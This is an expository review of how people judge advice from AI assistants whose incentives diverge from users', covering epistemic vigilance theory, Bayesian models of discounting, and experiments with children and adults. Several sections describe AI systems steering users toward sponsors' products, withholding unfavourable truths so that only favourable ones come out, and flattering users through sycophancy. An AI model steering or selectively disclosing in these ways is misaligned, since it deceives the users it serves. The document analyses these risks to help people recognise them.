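# Human epistemic vigilance toward AI advisors whose incentives diverge from the user's

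## What epistemic vigilance is and how an AI's incentives can diverge from the user's

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to decide whether to believe what others tell them. They assess the speaker's competence and motives, and the content of the message. People developed these checks for dealing with one another, but they now also take advice from AI systems such as ChatGPT about purchases, health, politics and personal decisions. Such a system can serve someone besides the user. A retailer may pay for the sales the system brings in, a campaign may instruct it to win votes, or its developer may have trained it to please. Researchers study whether people notice these interests and, if they do, whether they trust the advice less.

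### The checks on speaker and message

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) draw on philosophy, linguistics and psychology to develop the idea. They start from the point that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, which a false statement may do as well as a true one. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are, so the larger danger comes from their interests, which often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly. Because people keep communicating anyway, Sperber and colleagues infer that people calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

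A reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means being willing to share it with the particular listener. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, people can generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, even though she knows just as much about them. Judging each speaker separately on every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy.

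The check on content instead uses the related beliefs that a listener has to call up to understand a remark, since those beliefs may contradict it. Suppose the listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy mentions that Gil is 22. Medical training takes many years, so the listener must either doubt Lucy or give up the belief about Gil. A message passes this check if it doesn't contradict anything the listener knows.

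Sperber and colleagues claim that these checks run alongside understanding. They disagree with a view they find in the philosopher Thomas Reid and the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people believe by default and turn critical only when circumstances call for it. They object that a person who was not already watching could hardly recognise such circumstances. They compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, yet each keeps track of where the others are heading, mostly without being aware of it, and pays closer attention when someone looks careless or aggressive. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, as long as the trust isn't blind. Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions speculative.

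### Noticing a motive, reading its direction and allowing for it

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* gives the example of a person who wants a credit card. A close friend has done a lot of research, thinks the DoubleCash card is the best, and sends a link to the sign-up page. If the person signs up, the friend may also earn a referral bonus of $10, $100 or even $1,000. The paper splits the friend's motive into incentives (what the friend stands to gain) and intentions (how much the friend cares about the listener's welfare), and builds a formal model of how a listener should combine them.

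The bonus makes the recommendation weaker evidence, because the friend has a reason to make it whether or not the card is good. The friend may still have found the best card on the market and been glad of the extra money. To account for the bonus, the listener has to notice that a motive exists, work out which way it biases the advice, and adjust how much weight to give the advice accordingly.

This sequence resembles a general account of bias correction by Petty, Wegener and White (1998). *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* proposes that people must search for a possible bias, find one, have some theory of its direction and size, and be willing and able to correct for it. Neither wanting to be accurate nor thinking hard is enough, since even a very thoughtful person may be unaware of the influence.

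Each of the three steps can fail even when the other two work. If the link looks like any other and the friend doesn't mention the bonus, the listener doesn't notice the incentive. This listener might know how commissions distort advice and would have discounted the recommendation if they had known there was one.

Failure at the next step can leave a careful listener worse off than a careless one. Suppose the friend praises two cards and leans toward DoubleCash. The listener knows that one of the two pays a bonus but wrongly assumes it is the other card. The listener then marks down that card and ends up favoring DoubleCash, the card that pays the bonus, even more. Petty and colleagues allow for this outcome. In their account, a correction based on a wrong theory of the bias's direction can enlarge the bias it was meant to remove.

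Finally, a listener may know that the $1,000 comes from DoubleCash and still sign up after only a moment's hesitation. A 1994 review by Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), reported that awareness of an influence sometimes eliminates its effect and sometimes leads people to adjust too little. People can also adjust too much, as when a listener rejects the card out of hand because of a $10 bonus, even though it may be the best one available.

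*Detection* means noticing that someone is steering the advice and, in a stricter sense, being able to say toward what. *Discounting* means giving the advice less weight because of the speaker's motive. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, since a person can name the sponsor and still buy the product, or distrust all advice equally and so discount it heavily without detecting any steering.

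### How an AI's advice can come to serve someone else

A *divergent incentive* is a reward for giving advice that is not the best for the user. The reward may go to the company operating the AI, a sponsor or a client, or it may exist only in training. According to *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), developers can optimise AI systems to win customers' money, citizens' votes and users' attention. *Steering* is advice shaped to move the user toward the option that benefits someone else.

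The commercial case is closest to the referral bonus. An operator earns a commission on each sale, or a sponsor pays to have its product recommended. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why the company's assistant, Claude, will carry no advertising, and gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would go through the likely causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom. An assistant funded by advertising would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Helping the user and making a sale may often call for the same answer. When they do not, the user may struggle to tell which recommendation has a commercial motive, because the advertisement can be part of the answer. Anthropic has its own interest in this argument because it sells subscriptions to an ad-free product, while OpenAI's ChatGPT now carries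 advertising.

The law does little to align an AI's incentives with its user's. Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI has no such duty to its user, and that it could put an advertiser's interests ahead of the user's without the user knowing.

A client can also tell the system what to promote. AI companies sell access to their models to other businesses, which build shop assistants, tutors and helplines on them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business (the "developer"), then the user's. Users typically do not see what the business has written, and OpenAI acknowledges that the business's goals may not align with theirs. In one example, OpenAI says the model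 should comply when a business tells it that it is an agent for Acme store, that it should not bring up other stores, and that it should steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products.

A customer on Acme's own website can guess as much, but the guess is harder when a similar instruction sits behind a general shopping guide or a health helpline. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI itself, so a user who is short of money and asks about a paid plan should hear that the free one may be good enough. The rule does not cover a client's sales goals, which reach the model as legitimate instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use its own system-level instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose, but this covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outside businesses may steer a model's tone and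 even its point of view within safety limits. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet. According to *Moloch's Bargain*, model providers strictly guard election-related requests but have no comparable constraints on optimising models for sales or social media engagement.

Training can bias an AI's advice even when no third party pays to influence it. Developers commonly adjust a language model by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the kinds they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model learns *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with and validate users whether or not they are right. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that giving people what they want works when they can judge success immediately, but works less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the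 answer people want to hear often differs from the useful one. They want AI companies to offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval in the next turn.

Continued use is a related target, and one the developer does gain from. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) classes a developer's interest in engagement as a conflict of interest whenever engagement diverges from the user's welfare, even if no harm follows. Feedback that tracks real benefit to the user creates no conflict. Retraining a model to flatter less may well improve its answers, but the developer's interest in engagement remains and influences its next decision. OpenAI states that it intends to optimise for user benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on its site, but a user cannot check from inside a conversation whether the company keeps this commitment.

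### A speaker with nothing to gain

In all of these arrangements, the adviser is usually not the party who gains. The friend with the referral link both gives the advice and gains from it, so the listener can judge whether the friend would put $100 before the friendship. A chatbot collects no commission, and the sponsor, client or developer who gains takes no visible part in the conversation, so the user sees no one with a stake in the answer. If the bias comes from training for approval, there may be no one who wanted this user to hear this particular answer.

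An AI program may have no stake in the outcome of its advice, but the advice can still be biased, just as a printed brochure can be. Users can easily overlook this and fall into *perceived neutrality*, the belief that an AI has no stake in the outcome and is therefore impartial.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesises that chatbots may not trigger people's vigilance. People provisionally accept what they hear when they notice no reason to doubt it. One common reason for doubt is *persuasion knowledge*, which is what people know about persuaders' aims and tactics and use to resist them. A salesperson on commission triggers this knowledge, but a chatbot may not, because it presents itself as help and has no visible self-interest, though the organisation deploying it may have a great deal. Maynard says the hypothesis still needs direct tests and limits it to systems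 designed to be useful, excluding deliberate manipulation. Applying it to an assistant under a sponsor's instructions is a natural extension, but it goes beyond what Maynard proposes.

*Fluency*, or how easy a message is to read and understand, adds to the difficulty because people tend to take it as a sign of truth or knowledge. This makes some sense with human speakers, who usually need some command of a complicated subject to explain it smoothly, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it even when checking is easy, is an older concern from fields such as aviation and medicine. It differs from perceived neutrality because a shopper who believes a machine is neutral may still check a product's price and specifications, but never wonder why the machine listed that product first.

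### Steering is different from honest error

Many warnings to users are about AI systems' plain mistakes, but steering calls for a different kind of caution. An assistant may explain interest rates, late fees and credit scores correctly for months, then recommend a credit card because the card's issuer sponsors it. Its good record is evidence of competence but very little evidence of its motives, and may make the paid recommendation more persuasive, much as Joan's expertise helps her to sell a print. Improving the system's accuracy would not prevent this, because the recommendation does not come from a lack of knowledge.

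Nor does steering require a false statement. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) works through a small theoretical example of how true information can lose its value. A user must choose between product A, which is always worth 0 to her, and product B, which has two features. B is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. The AI knows the features, the user does not, and the AI may reveal only one. Its incentives lead it to reveal a good feature whenever there is one. Suppose it does so. The user can rule out the case in which both features are bad, which leaves three equally likely cases, and only one of them has both features good. The expected value of B is therefore

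2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0,

exactly what A offers. The advice is true, and it is worth nothing even to a perfectly rational user who knows how the AI behaves.

If the AI had picked the feature at random, the same message would have been useful. The other feature would be good half the time, so B would be worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5. A user who wrongly assumes the feature was picked at random will calculate that value and buy B with unwarranted confidence. The AI in this example gains nothing from the purchase, so it is not steering in the full sense. A seller's assistant that does gain could use the same method, and a user who checked only the content of its message would find nothing wrong.

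It is unclear whether people can learn to watch for this. Maynard notes that much human scepticism is learned, and that people became warier of advertising over the twentieth century as they grew used to it. They might similarly become warier of AI advice if steering leaves patterns they can recognise. Unlike most advertisements, though, a steered answer may not name the firm that wants the sale.

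## Theory: how a listener should allow for a speaker's motives

A listener who knows that a speaker earns a referral bonus still has to decide how much it should count against the recommendation. Probability theory gives an exact answer once the listener has some idea of what the speaker wants. Few people do this calculation in their heads, but researchers can use it as a standard for assessing people's judgments.

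### Working back from the advice to the motive

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) starts from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of conversation. A speaker imagines how a naive listener would take each possible remark and picks the one that works best. The real listener knows this and uses it to infer what the speaker meant. If someone has to guess whether a woman's pet is the dog or the elephant, she says that her pet barks. Saying that it is a mammal would be equally true but wouldn't help the listener tell which animal is hers.

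Most researchers who use the framework assume that speakers want to help, and those who study deception assume that speakers want only to deceive. Oktar and colleagues allow for any motive between these two. They write R_L for what the listener gains from an action and R_S for what the speaker gains if the listener takes it. At a trial, a defendant gains from an acquittal whether or not he is guilty, so his R_S for that verdict is high. An eyewitness usually has little at stake, so hers is close to zero.

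The speaker then weighs the two gains against each other:

R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

The weight λ (lambda) stands for benevolence and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the speaker cares only about their own gain, and at 1 only about the listener's.

In the credit card example, suppose DoubleCash pays the speaker a bonus worth 1 and the rival card pays nothing, but the rival is worth 1 to the listener and DoubleCash is worth 0. A close friend with λ = 0.8 values a sign-up for DoubleCash at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and a sign-up for the rival at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the friend recommends the rival. For a stranger with λ = 0.2, the two values are reversed, so the stranger recommends DoubleCash.

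Real speakers are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives each possible remark a probability:

P(u) ∝ exp[β × Σ R(a) × π(a | u)]

Here u is the remark, a is an action, and π(a | u) is the chance that a naive listener takes that action after hearing the remark. The sum runs over all the actions open to the listener. The number β sets how reliably the speaker picks the remark that serves them best. They pick a remark at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the best one when β is very large.

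The last step belongs to the listener, who reverses the speaker's reasoning with Bayes' rule:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The first term on the right is the chance that this speaker would have made this remark if the card were as good as the listener supposes. The other terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's gain, the card and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure about the speaker's motives averages over the possibilities. If the speaker would have been just as likely to recommend the card if it were bad, the recommendation carries no information about the card's quality.

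For example, suppose that β is 3, that each card is equally likely to be the better one, and that a naive listener always follows the recommendation. When the stranger recommends DoubleCash without a bonus, the listener should be 65% confident that it is the better card. With the bonus, that confidence should fall to 53%. When the close friend recommends it, the bonus should lower the listener's confidence only from 92% to 87%, because the friend would usually give up the bonus if the other card were better.

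This fall is an example of *explaining away*. A speaker may recommend a card because it is good or because the bonus is good. Once the listener learns of the bonus, the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is good, because the bonus could also explain it. The bonus alone is not evidence against the card, so someone who heard about it but received no recommendation should think no worse of DoubleCash than before.

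The figure for the stranger without a bonus is only 65% because a stranger has little reason to choose carefully. If λ were zero and there were no bonus, the speaker would have no reason to prefer either card, and the recommendation would be worthless. In the model, then, a speaker with nothing to gain is worth believing only if they also give some weight to the listener's outcome. The model leaves out competence by assuming that the speaker knows which card is better.

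### When the speaker's gain is good news

Everything so far assumes that the speaker's gain and the listener's gain are unrelated. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* extends the model to cases where they are linked. In one example, the card company splits a bonus equally between the friend and the new customer. In another, a drug company pays doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

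The extension uses a number ρ (rho) between −1 and 1 for the strength of the link. If R_L and R_S can each be 0 or 1, and ρ is not negative, the chance that the action is good for the listener when the speaker gains x is

P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρx

If the speaker's and listener's payoffs are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the listener has a 50% chance of gaining, whatever the speaker earns. If ρ = 0.8, that chance is 90% when the speaker gains and 10% when the speaker does not, so a large bonus for the speaker is a reason to trust the advice more. When ρ is negative, their interests conflict, and the speaker's gain is a sign of the listener's loss.

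A listener could save effort with a simple rule, such as subtracting the speaker's bonus from the speaker's benevolence. This rule gives much the same answers as the full model when the speaker's and listener's gains are unrelated. When the two share the gains, however, a larger bonus should raise trust, and the rule lowers it. In an experiment with human advisers, people did not follow the rule in that case.

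A company's profit from an AI assistant is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust the assistant. A firm that keeps subscribers only as long as its advice turns out well gains more when they do, whereas a firm that collects the same commission on good and bad products earns no more when its users choose well. Users who discount both firms' advice equally have noticed the profit motive but misjudged how it affects the advice.

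### When the listener does not know whether anyone is paying

In the simplest version of the model, the listener knows what the speaker stands to gain. Someone asking a chatbot about headphones usually doesn't know this, and a smaller calculation shows how much that matters.

Suppose an option is equally likely to be better or worse than the alternative. An unpaid adviser recommends it 90% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it is worse. A paid adviser always recommends it. Let b be the chance that someone is paying the adviser. If the option is better, the chance of a recommendation is

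0.9 × (1 − b) + b = 0.9 + 0.1b

and if it is worse, the chance is

0.1 × (1 − b) + b = 0.1 + 0.9b.

Because the two cases were equally likely to begin with, the chance that a recommended option really is better is the first figure divided by the sum of both:

(0.9 + 0.1b) / (1 + b)

| Chance that someone pays the adviser (b) | Correct belief after a recommendation | Belief of a listener who assumes b = 0 | Excess confidence (percentage points) |
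|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 90% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 90% | 27 |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 40 |

Of a hundred listeners, twenty have a paid adviser. All twenty hear a recommendation, and it is right for ten of them. Of the eighty with an unpaid adviser, forty hear a recommendation, and it is right for thirty-six. In total, forty-six of the sixty recommendations are right, which gives the 77%. Twenty of the sixty came from a paid adviser, so a listener who has just heard a recommendation should put the chance that the adviser is paid at one in three, even though only one adviser in five is paid.

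A listener who assumes that b is zero reasons correctly from a false premise and ends up overconfident. A cynic who treats every adviser as paid ends up underconfident, staying at 50% when b is 0.2 and the evidence supports 77%.

It also matters which option the adviser would be paid to recommend. If the adviser rejects that option, the listener can be 90% sure that the alternative is better, even when b is high, because a paid adviser would never reject it. If the listener knows that one adviser in five takes money but doesn't know which of the two sellers is paying, their best estimate is an 82% chance that the product the adviser names is better. That estimate is too high if the named product is the sponsored one and too low if it is the rival.

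A listener can discount advice correctly and still follow it. Even when b is 0.5, the recommended option is more likely than not to be the better one, and a listener with no other information should take it. The lower confidence matters when the option costs more, when other evidence points against it, or when a second opinion is easy to get. So when people in an experiment follow steered advice, their choice alone does not prove that they failed to allow for the motive. Researchers also need to know how confident the participants were, or what they would have chosen without the advice.

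### What leads people to suspect a motive

The calculation takes b as given, but people have to estimate it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) offers an account of how they do so, based on shoppers and marketers. It treats shoppers as active parties with their own goals. Over the years, people build up beliefs about what sellers want, which tactics sellers use, how those tactics work on the mind and how best to respond. They apply these beliefs when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them.

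People interpret a statement differently once they recognize the speaker's motive. A shop assistant's compliment about a coat sounds like an opinion, but it may sound like a sales technique once the customer remembers that the assistant earns a commission. The customer can also judge the coat and the shop separately, and may decide that the coat does fit but that they will not come back.

Persuasion knowledge should therefore activate when the listener sees a goal, such as a commission, or recognizes a tactic, such as the claim that only two items are left. Either cue gives the listener a reason to raise b. The theory explains when people start to allow for a motive, and the Bayesian model shows how much they should allow for it.

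*Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed that persuasion knowledge can make people think better of a seller and the product when the seller's tactic is credible. This fits the prediction about shared gains. Offering a full refund is a sales tactic, for example, but it would cost the seller a lot if the product were poor.

### What keeps most advice honest

A low estimate of b is sensible in ordinary conversation, since most people tell the truth most of the time. Researchers disagree about why people are usually truthful, and the reason affects whether the same estimate is safe when the advisor is a machine.

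Sperber and colleagues think communication has stayed worthwhile mainly because listeners check what they are told. Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, has since gathered evidence that propaganda, advertising and other attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. Maynard cites this work as a sign that human defences are generally good.

Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), separates watching for deception from catching it, and argues that people are bad at catching it. In the typical experiment, participants watch video clips of strangers and judge whether each one is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that measured this, 5 found that liars avert their gaze more, 6 found that truth-tellers do, and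 35 found no relationship. Training and police experience do not help much. Michaelian adopts communication researcher Timothy Levine's suggestion that the four points above chance come from a few very bad liars whom almost everyone catches.

If listeners are this poor at spotting lies and people still gain from talking to each other, most speakers must be honest for other reasons. Michaelian names three deterrents to lying. A liar risks losing other people's trust, normally socialised people feel bad about lying, and lying takes effort because the liar has to suppress the truth, keep the story coherent and watch how the listener is taking it. Where these deterrents keep lies rare, accepting what people say is a good policy, provided that the listener checks more carefully when something seems odd.

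Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that listeners' vigilance largely explains why speakers are honest. His disagreement with Michaelian is partly about terminology. Lying damages a speaker's reputation only if somebody discovers the lie. Michaelian accepts that people often do so later, from physical evidence or third parties, but he reserves the word "vigilance" for detecting lies in the moment.

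The lie-detection figures are also weaker evidence against vigilance toward motives than they look. Participants in the typical study judge a stranger's manner without knowing what the stranger stands to gain. Their 54% accuracy suggests that people can't read deception from a face, but it is little evidence of whether they would discount advice from someone they knew was earning a commission. In one study Michaelian reviews, children of four and over who were told that a puppet was a big liar concluded the opposite of whatever it told them. He objects that this shows only how children use information they already have. With a chatbot, though, how people use such information is most of what matters, because written advice comes without a face or tone of voice to inspect.

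Advice can mislead through selected truths, which even a perfect lie detector would miss. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The listener has to ask why the investigator chose that fact.

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker rejects the idea that listeners have a standing right to assume that a speaker is trustworthy. She argues that they must stay alert enough to notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness, though they need not investigate a stranger before believing them about the time. Listeners may assume by default that a speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is competent on everyday matters, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On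 subjects where people are often wrong, listeners need to know something about the particular speaker's abilities.

Fricker holds that a listener's main task is to explain why the speaker made a remark, and that whether to believe it follows from this explanation. She ranks this above relying on the speaker's past accuracy, because a theory of why someone speaks can warn the listener of a case that the record does not cover. Her claim that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner is less convincing, since lie-detection studies suggest otherwise.

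Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, questions whether listeners need to monitor speakers at all. Someone who reaches blindfolded into a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones will usually pick red, so they don't need to inspect each marble if they only want to pick red most of the time. Likewise, if social norms keep most speakers honest, a listener can form mostly true beliefs without monitoring anybody. Herbert concludes that anyone who thinks monitoring is necessary for knowledge needs a reason other than reliability. The argument depends on the listener being in an environment where most speakers are honest.

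### A speaker with no reputation or conscience

None of the deterrents to dishonesty that Michaelian lists applies to a chatbot that steers users for a sponsor. It feels no guilt, loses no friends, and can produce a slanted paragraph as easily as a fair one. His account is therefore the least reassuring here, because those deterrents are the main reason for trusting speakers by default, and he holds that listeners have little else to protect them. In a footnote, Michaelian allows that the habit of believing people may have suited small groups, where lies came out later, better than it suits a society full of one-time encounters.

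The companies behind a chatbot do have reputations, and the people who work for them have consciences. On the view of Sperber and colleagues, vigilant users could keep these companies honest by leaving when they discovered steering. That depends on whether users can discover it. In the earlier case where b is 0.2, recommendations are right 77% of the time instead of the expected 90%. A user who kept careful records would need roughly 40 recommendations of known quality to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Someone buying headphones will rarely get that many. A journalist or researcher who put the same question to the chatbot thousands of times could find the pattern much sooner. Sperber and colleagues expect vigilance to be social as well as individual, so their theory allows for this kind of outside testing.

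Fricker's requirement to monitor the speaker still holds, but the usual signs of insincerity are missing. She allows listeners to presume sincerity because nearly all human remarks that seem sincere are sincere, but nobody has established the same for an assistant under a sponsor's instructions. To explain why a chatbot recommended a product, a user would need to consider which company runs it, how that company makes money and what instructions it gave the chatbot. On Fricker's principles, a user who can't find this out would seem to have no right to take the recommendation on trust.

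Herbert's argument gives users of honest assistants some reason to relax, but it does not carry over to assistants steered by a sponsor. Accepting advice without checking it is safe only while good advice greatly outnumbers bad, and a sponsor pays to change what the assistant says.

### Maynard's hypothesis and its weak points

The theory so far concerns what users ought to do. Maynard hypothesizes, though not in these terms, that they will in fact leave their estimate of b near zero. He calls a chatbot's fluency, warmth and apparent disinterest *honest non-signals* because, he argues, they are genuine but do not mean what they would mean in a person.

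Like fluency, patience, attentiveness and referrals are weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Someone who is patient and attentive gives up time they could have spent elsewhere, and an expert who refers someone to a colleague shows that they know the limits of their own knowledge. These signs are evidence because they are hard to fake or require a sacrifice, but a language model produces warmth as easily as fluent prose.

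People already know how to ignore some claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertisement that calls a product the best in the world. According to Maynard, a chatbot might be harder to discount because it has no visible motive, its answers look as though they took effort, and they respond to what the user asked.

Suppose, in the worked example, that sponsored and unsponsored assistants are equally warm and fluent. Warmth and fluency are then no evidence of whether an assistant is sponsored, so a rational user should leave b unchanged. A user who feels reassured and lowers b has made a mistake, even though nothing about the assistant's manner was false.

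Fluency may be the hardest of these cues to set aside. Maynard cites experiments in which easily read statements seemed truer even to people who knew better, and another in which warnings did not remove the effect. But those experiments concerned how true a statement seems, not whether its source has something to gain, so a reader could find a sentence convincing and still suspect the firm behind it.

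Maynard's hypothesis leaves out deliberate steering, and extending it to such cases requires an extra assumption. The software is disinterested, as it appears to be, but the service that earns a commission through it is not. For users to be fooled in the way the hypothesis suggests, they must also fail to think of the company behind the software. That is plausible but needs its own evidence. Maynard expects users to become more careful if warned that a system may be trying to mislead them, and experiments that disclose a chatbot's motive test much the same expectation.

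Much of the argument also rests on a comparison with the immune system, which can miss a new germ because it has no template for it. The comparison illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. Unlike an immune system, a person can ask who profits from a recommendation, even when the source is new to them. People have also long dealt with fluent, warm persuaders, since good salespeople are both. If chatbots persuade people who would resist a salesperson, the most likely reason is that people see no motive behind the chatbot's advice. Researchers could test this by keeping a chatbot's wording the same and varying only what users know about who pays for it. If knowing the sponsor made no difference, fluency and warmth would matter more than this objection allows.

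People learn much of their vigilance, so any weakness toward chatbots might be temporary. Maynard thinks repeated and obvious errors could teach users to be careful, and that people are safer when they know the subject well, compare several sources or treat a decision as important. But steering produces few obvious errors. Someone steered to the second-best headphones may be happy with them and never find out that better ones cost the same.

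Maynard speculates that sophisticated users could be more exposed than others, partly because they trust themselves to notice problems. An expert programmer who catches every function that a chatbot invents may feel well protected. But that practice would not help with a suggestion to use a particular company's paid service, if the code works and the service does what the chatbot promised. Nobody has tested this speculation directly, and Maynard allows that long experience might just as well make such users better judges.

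## Experiments with human advisors who have something to gain

Psychologists were studying how people treat human advisors who have something to gain long before chatbots gave advice. The advisor might be a friend with a referral link or a student who earns more by overstating a price. The results are a baseline for judging how people treat a machine. Participants do well in some of these experiments and badly in others. Much depends on whether the researchers tell them about the motive or leave them to notice it, and on whether they only rate the advice or must also give their own answer.

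### How children come to doubt an interested speaker

Young children are very trusting. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which three- and four-year-olds looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. Before each guess, a woman pointed to a bowl. The children heard that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they guessed wrong, and she always pointed to the empty bowl. They saw where the sticker was at the end of each round, but after ten rounds the youngest children had still not learned to pick the other bowl.

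The medium seems to matter. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* compares this result with versions in which the adult placed a marker or an arrow on the empty spot instead of pointing or speaking. Three-year-olds caught on faster in those versions. They may have trusted familiar forms of communication more, or they may have kept trusting the adult and decided that they had misread the arrow.

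Children of this age do better when they can choose between speakers. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. Even the three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to that from a mean one. Children did not understand that what a known liar told them was false until they were four. At around four, they also began to recognise lies told with the intent to deceive them, and they kept improving at this over the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these are separate parts of vigilance that develop at different times.

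Mascaro and Morin doubt that three-year-olds lack the skills to be vigilant. Children that age already reject a confident adult's claim if it contradicts what they have seen or remember. Two-year-olds make jokes by calling things by the wrong name, so they have some grasp of false statements. Three-year-olds are also poor deceivers, and in hide-and-seek they announce where they are going to hide. Mascaro and Morin think three-year-olds could be vigilant but seldom are, because they expect people to be honest. Maynard's hypothesis about chatbots also concerns people who have defences but see no reason to use them.

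Self-interest is harder for children to interpret than meanness. In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) told children stories in which a character could win a prize. In one, described in Jarrett's *You would say that* (2005), Michael runs a race with an unclear finish. The sixty children were in three groups, with average ages of 6, 8 and 10. The two older groups, like adults, were more likely to believe Michael if he said he had lost than if he said he had won. The six-year-olds were more likely to believe him if he said he had won. They seem to have noticed that Michael wanted to win, but mistakenly taken this as a sign that he had.

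In a second experiment, the children learned that a character's claim was false and were asked why he had made it. Even the six-year-olds tended to call the claim a lie if it served his interests and a mistake if it went against them. Only the twelve-year-olds often chose a third answer, that his wishes had biased his judgment without his knowing it. Adults can underrate this kind of bias too, which is one reason, discussed below, why they discount advice too little.

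Most of this research comes from cities in the United States and Western Europe. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, tested 64 children aged four to eight in a village in northern Namibia whose community lived by hunting and gathering until recently. One child saw which of two balls contained candy and placed a stick as a hint for another child, who then chose a ball. In one version, the two children won or lost together. In the other, the first child got the candy if the second chose wrongly.

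The children distrusted hints more when they were competing, even though few of them gave false hints in either version. They received no feedback between the test rounds, so they could not have learned this distrust from a partner who cheated. They seem to have worked it out from the payoffs, which they had to explain correctly before playing. Because most hints were honest, a child who rejected one usually gave up candy.

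### Adults who know the incentive

Adults reason fairly well about an advisor's stated incentive. In the first experiment of *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, 626 American adults each read one kind of story, about a credit card, a house or a prescription. In the credit card story, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a card and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The housing and medical stories varied estate agents' commissions and drug companies' payments in the same way. For each of the sixteen combinations of advisor and incentive, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the recommended option was much better than the others.

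Participants also rated how much each advisor cared about them and how attractive each bonus would be. The researchers put these ratings into their Bayesian model and compared its predictions with the participants' judgments. Larger incentives lowered people's opinion of the recommended option, but less so when the advisor cared more about the listener. Across the sixteen combinations, the average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for prescriptions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

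Individual participants varied a good deal around the averages. The correlation between a single participant's ratings and the model averaged .60, and it was positive for 85% of participants. Simply subtracting the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence predicted the ratings as well as the model did, and each accounted for about 32% of the variation. The first experiment therefore shows that people discount advice in the right direction and take friendship into account, but they could do this without anything like Bayesian reasoning.

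The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by using linked gains, such as the shared referral bonus. In the housing story, houses with high commissions were also selling at steep discounts because the owners were in a hurry. Higher incentives now made people think better of the recommendation. Their average judgments correlated with the Bayesian model at .96 in all three stories. The same judgments correlated negatively with the subtraction rule, at −.59 for credit cards, −.49 for prescriptions and −.21 for houses, though the housing result could easily be chance.

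A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have fitted the second experiment well. But to know when to add or subtract, a person using such rules would still have to understand which way the motive biases the advice.

These participants had a lot of help. They read exactly what the advisor would earn. In the second experiment, they also read an explanation of how the two sides' gains were connected, answered a question about it and learned whether they were right. The researchers then excluded 83 people who had not understood the connection, roughly one in nine of those they recruited. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by trusting the wrong person.

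Even with this help, some people may discount advice too much. In an earlier version of the credit card study with 77 participants, Oktar and colleagues found that ratings of a stranger's recommendation fell below the neutral midpoint, meaning that people thought the card was probably worse than others. A bonus unrelated to the card's quality is no evidence against the card, so participants may have suspected that companies pay the largest bonuses to sell their worst cards.

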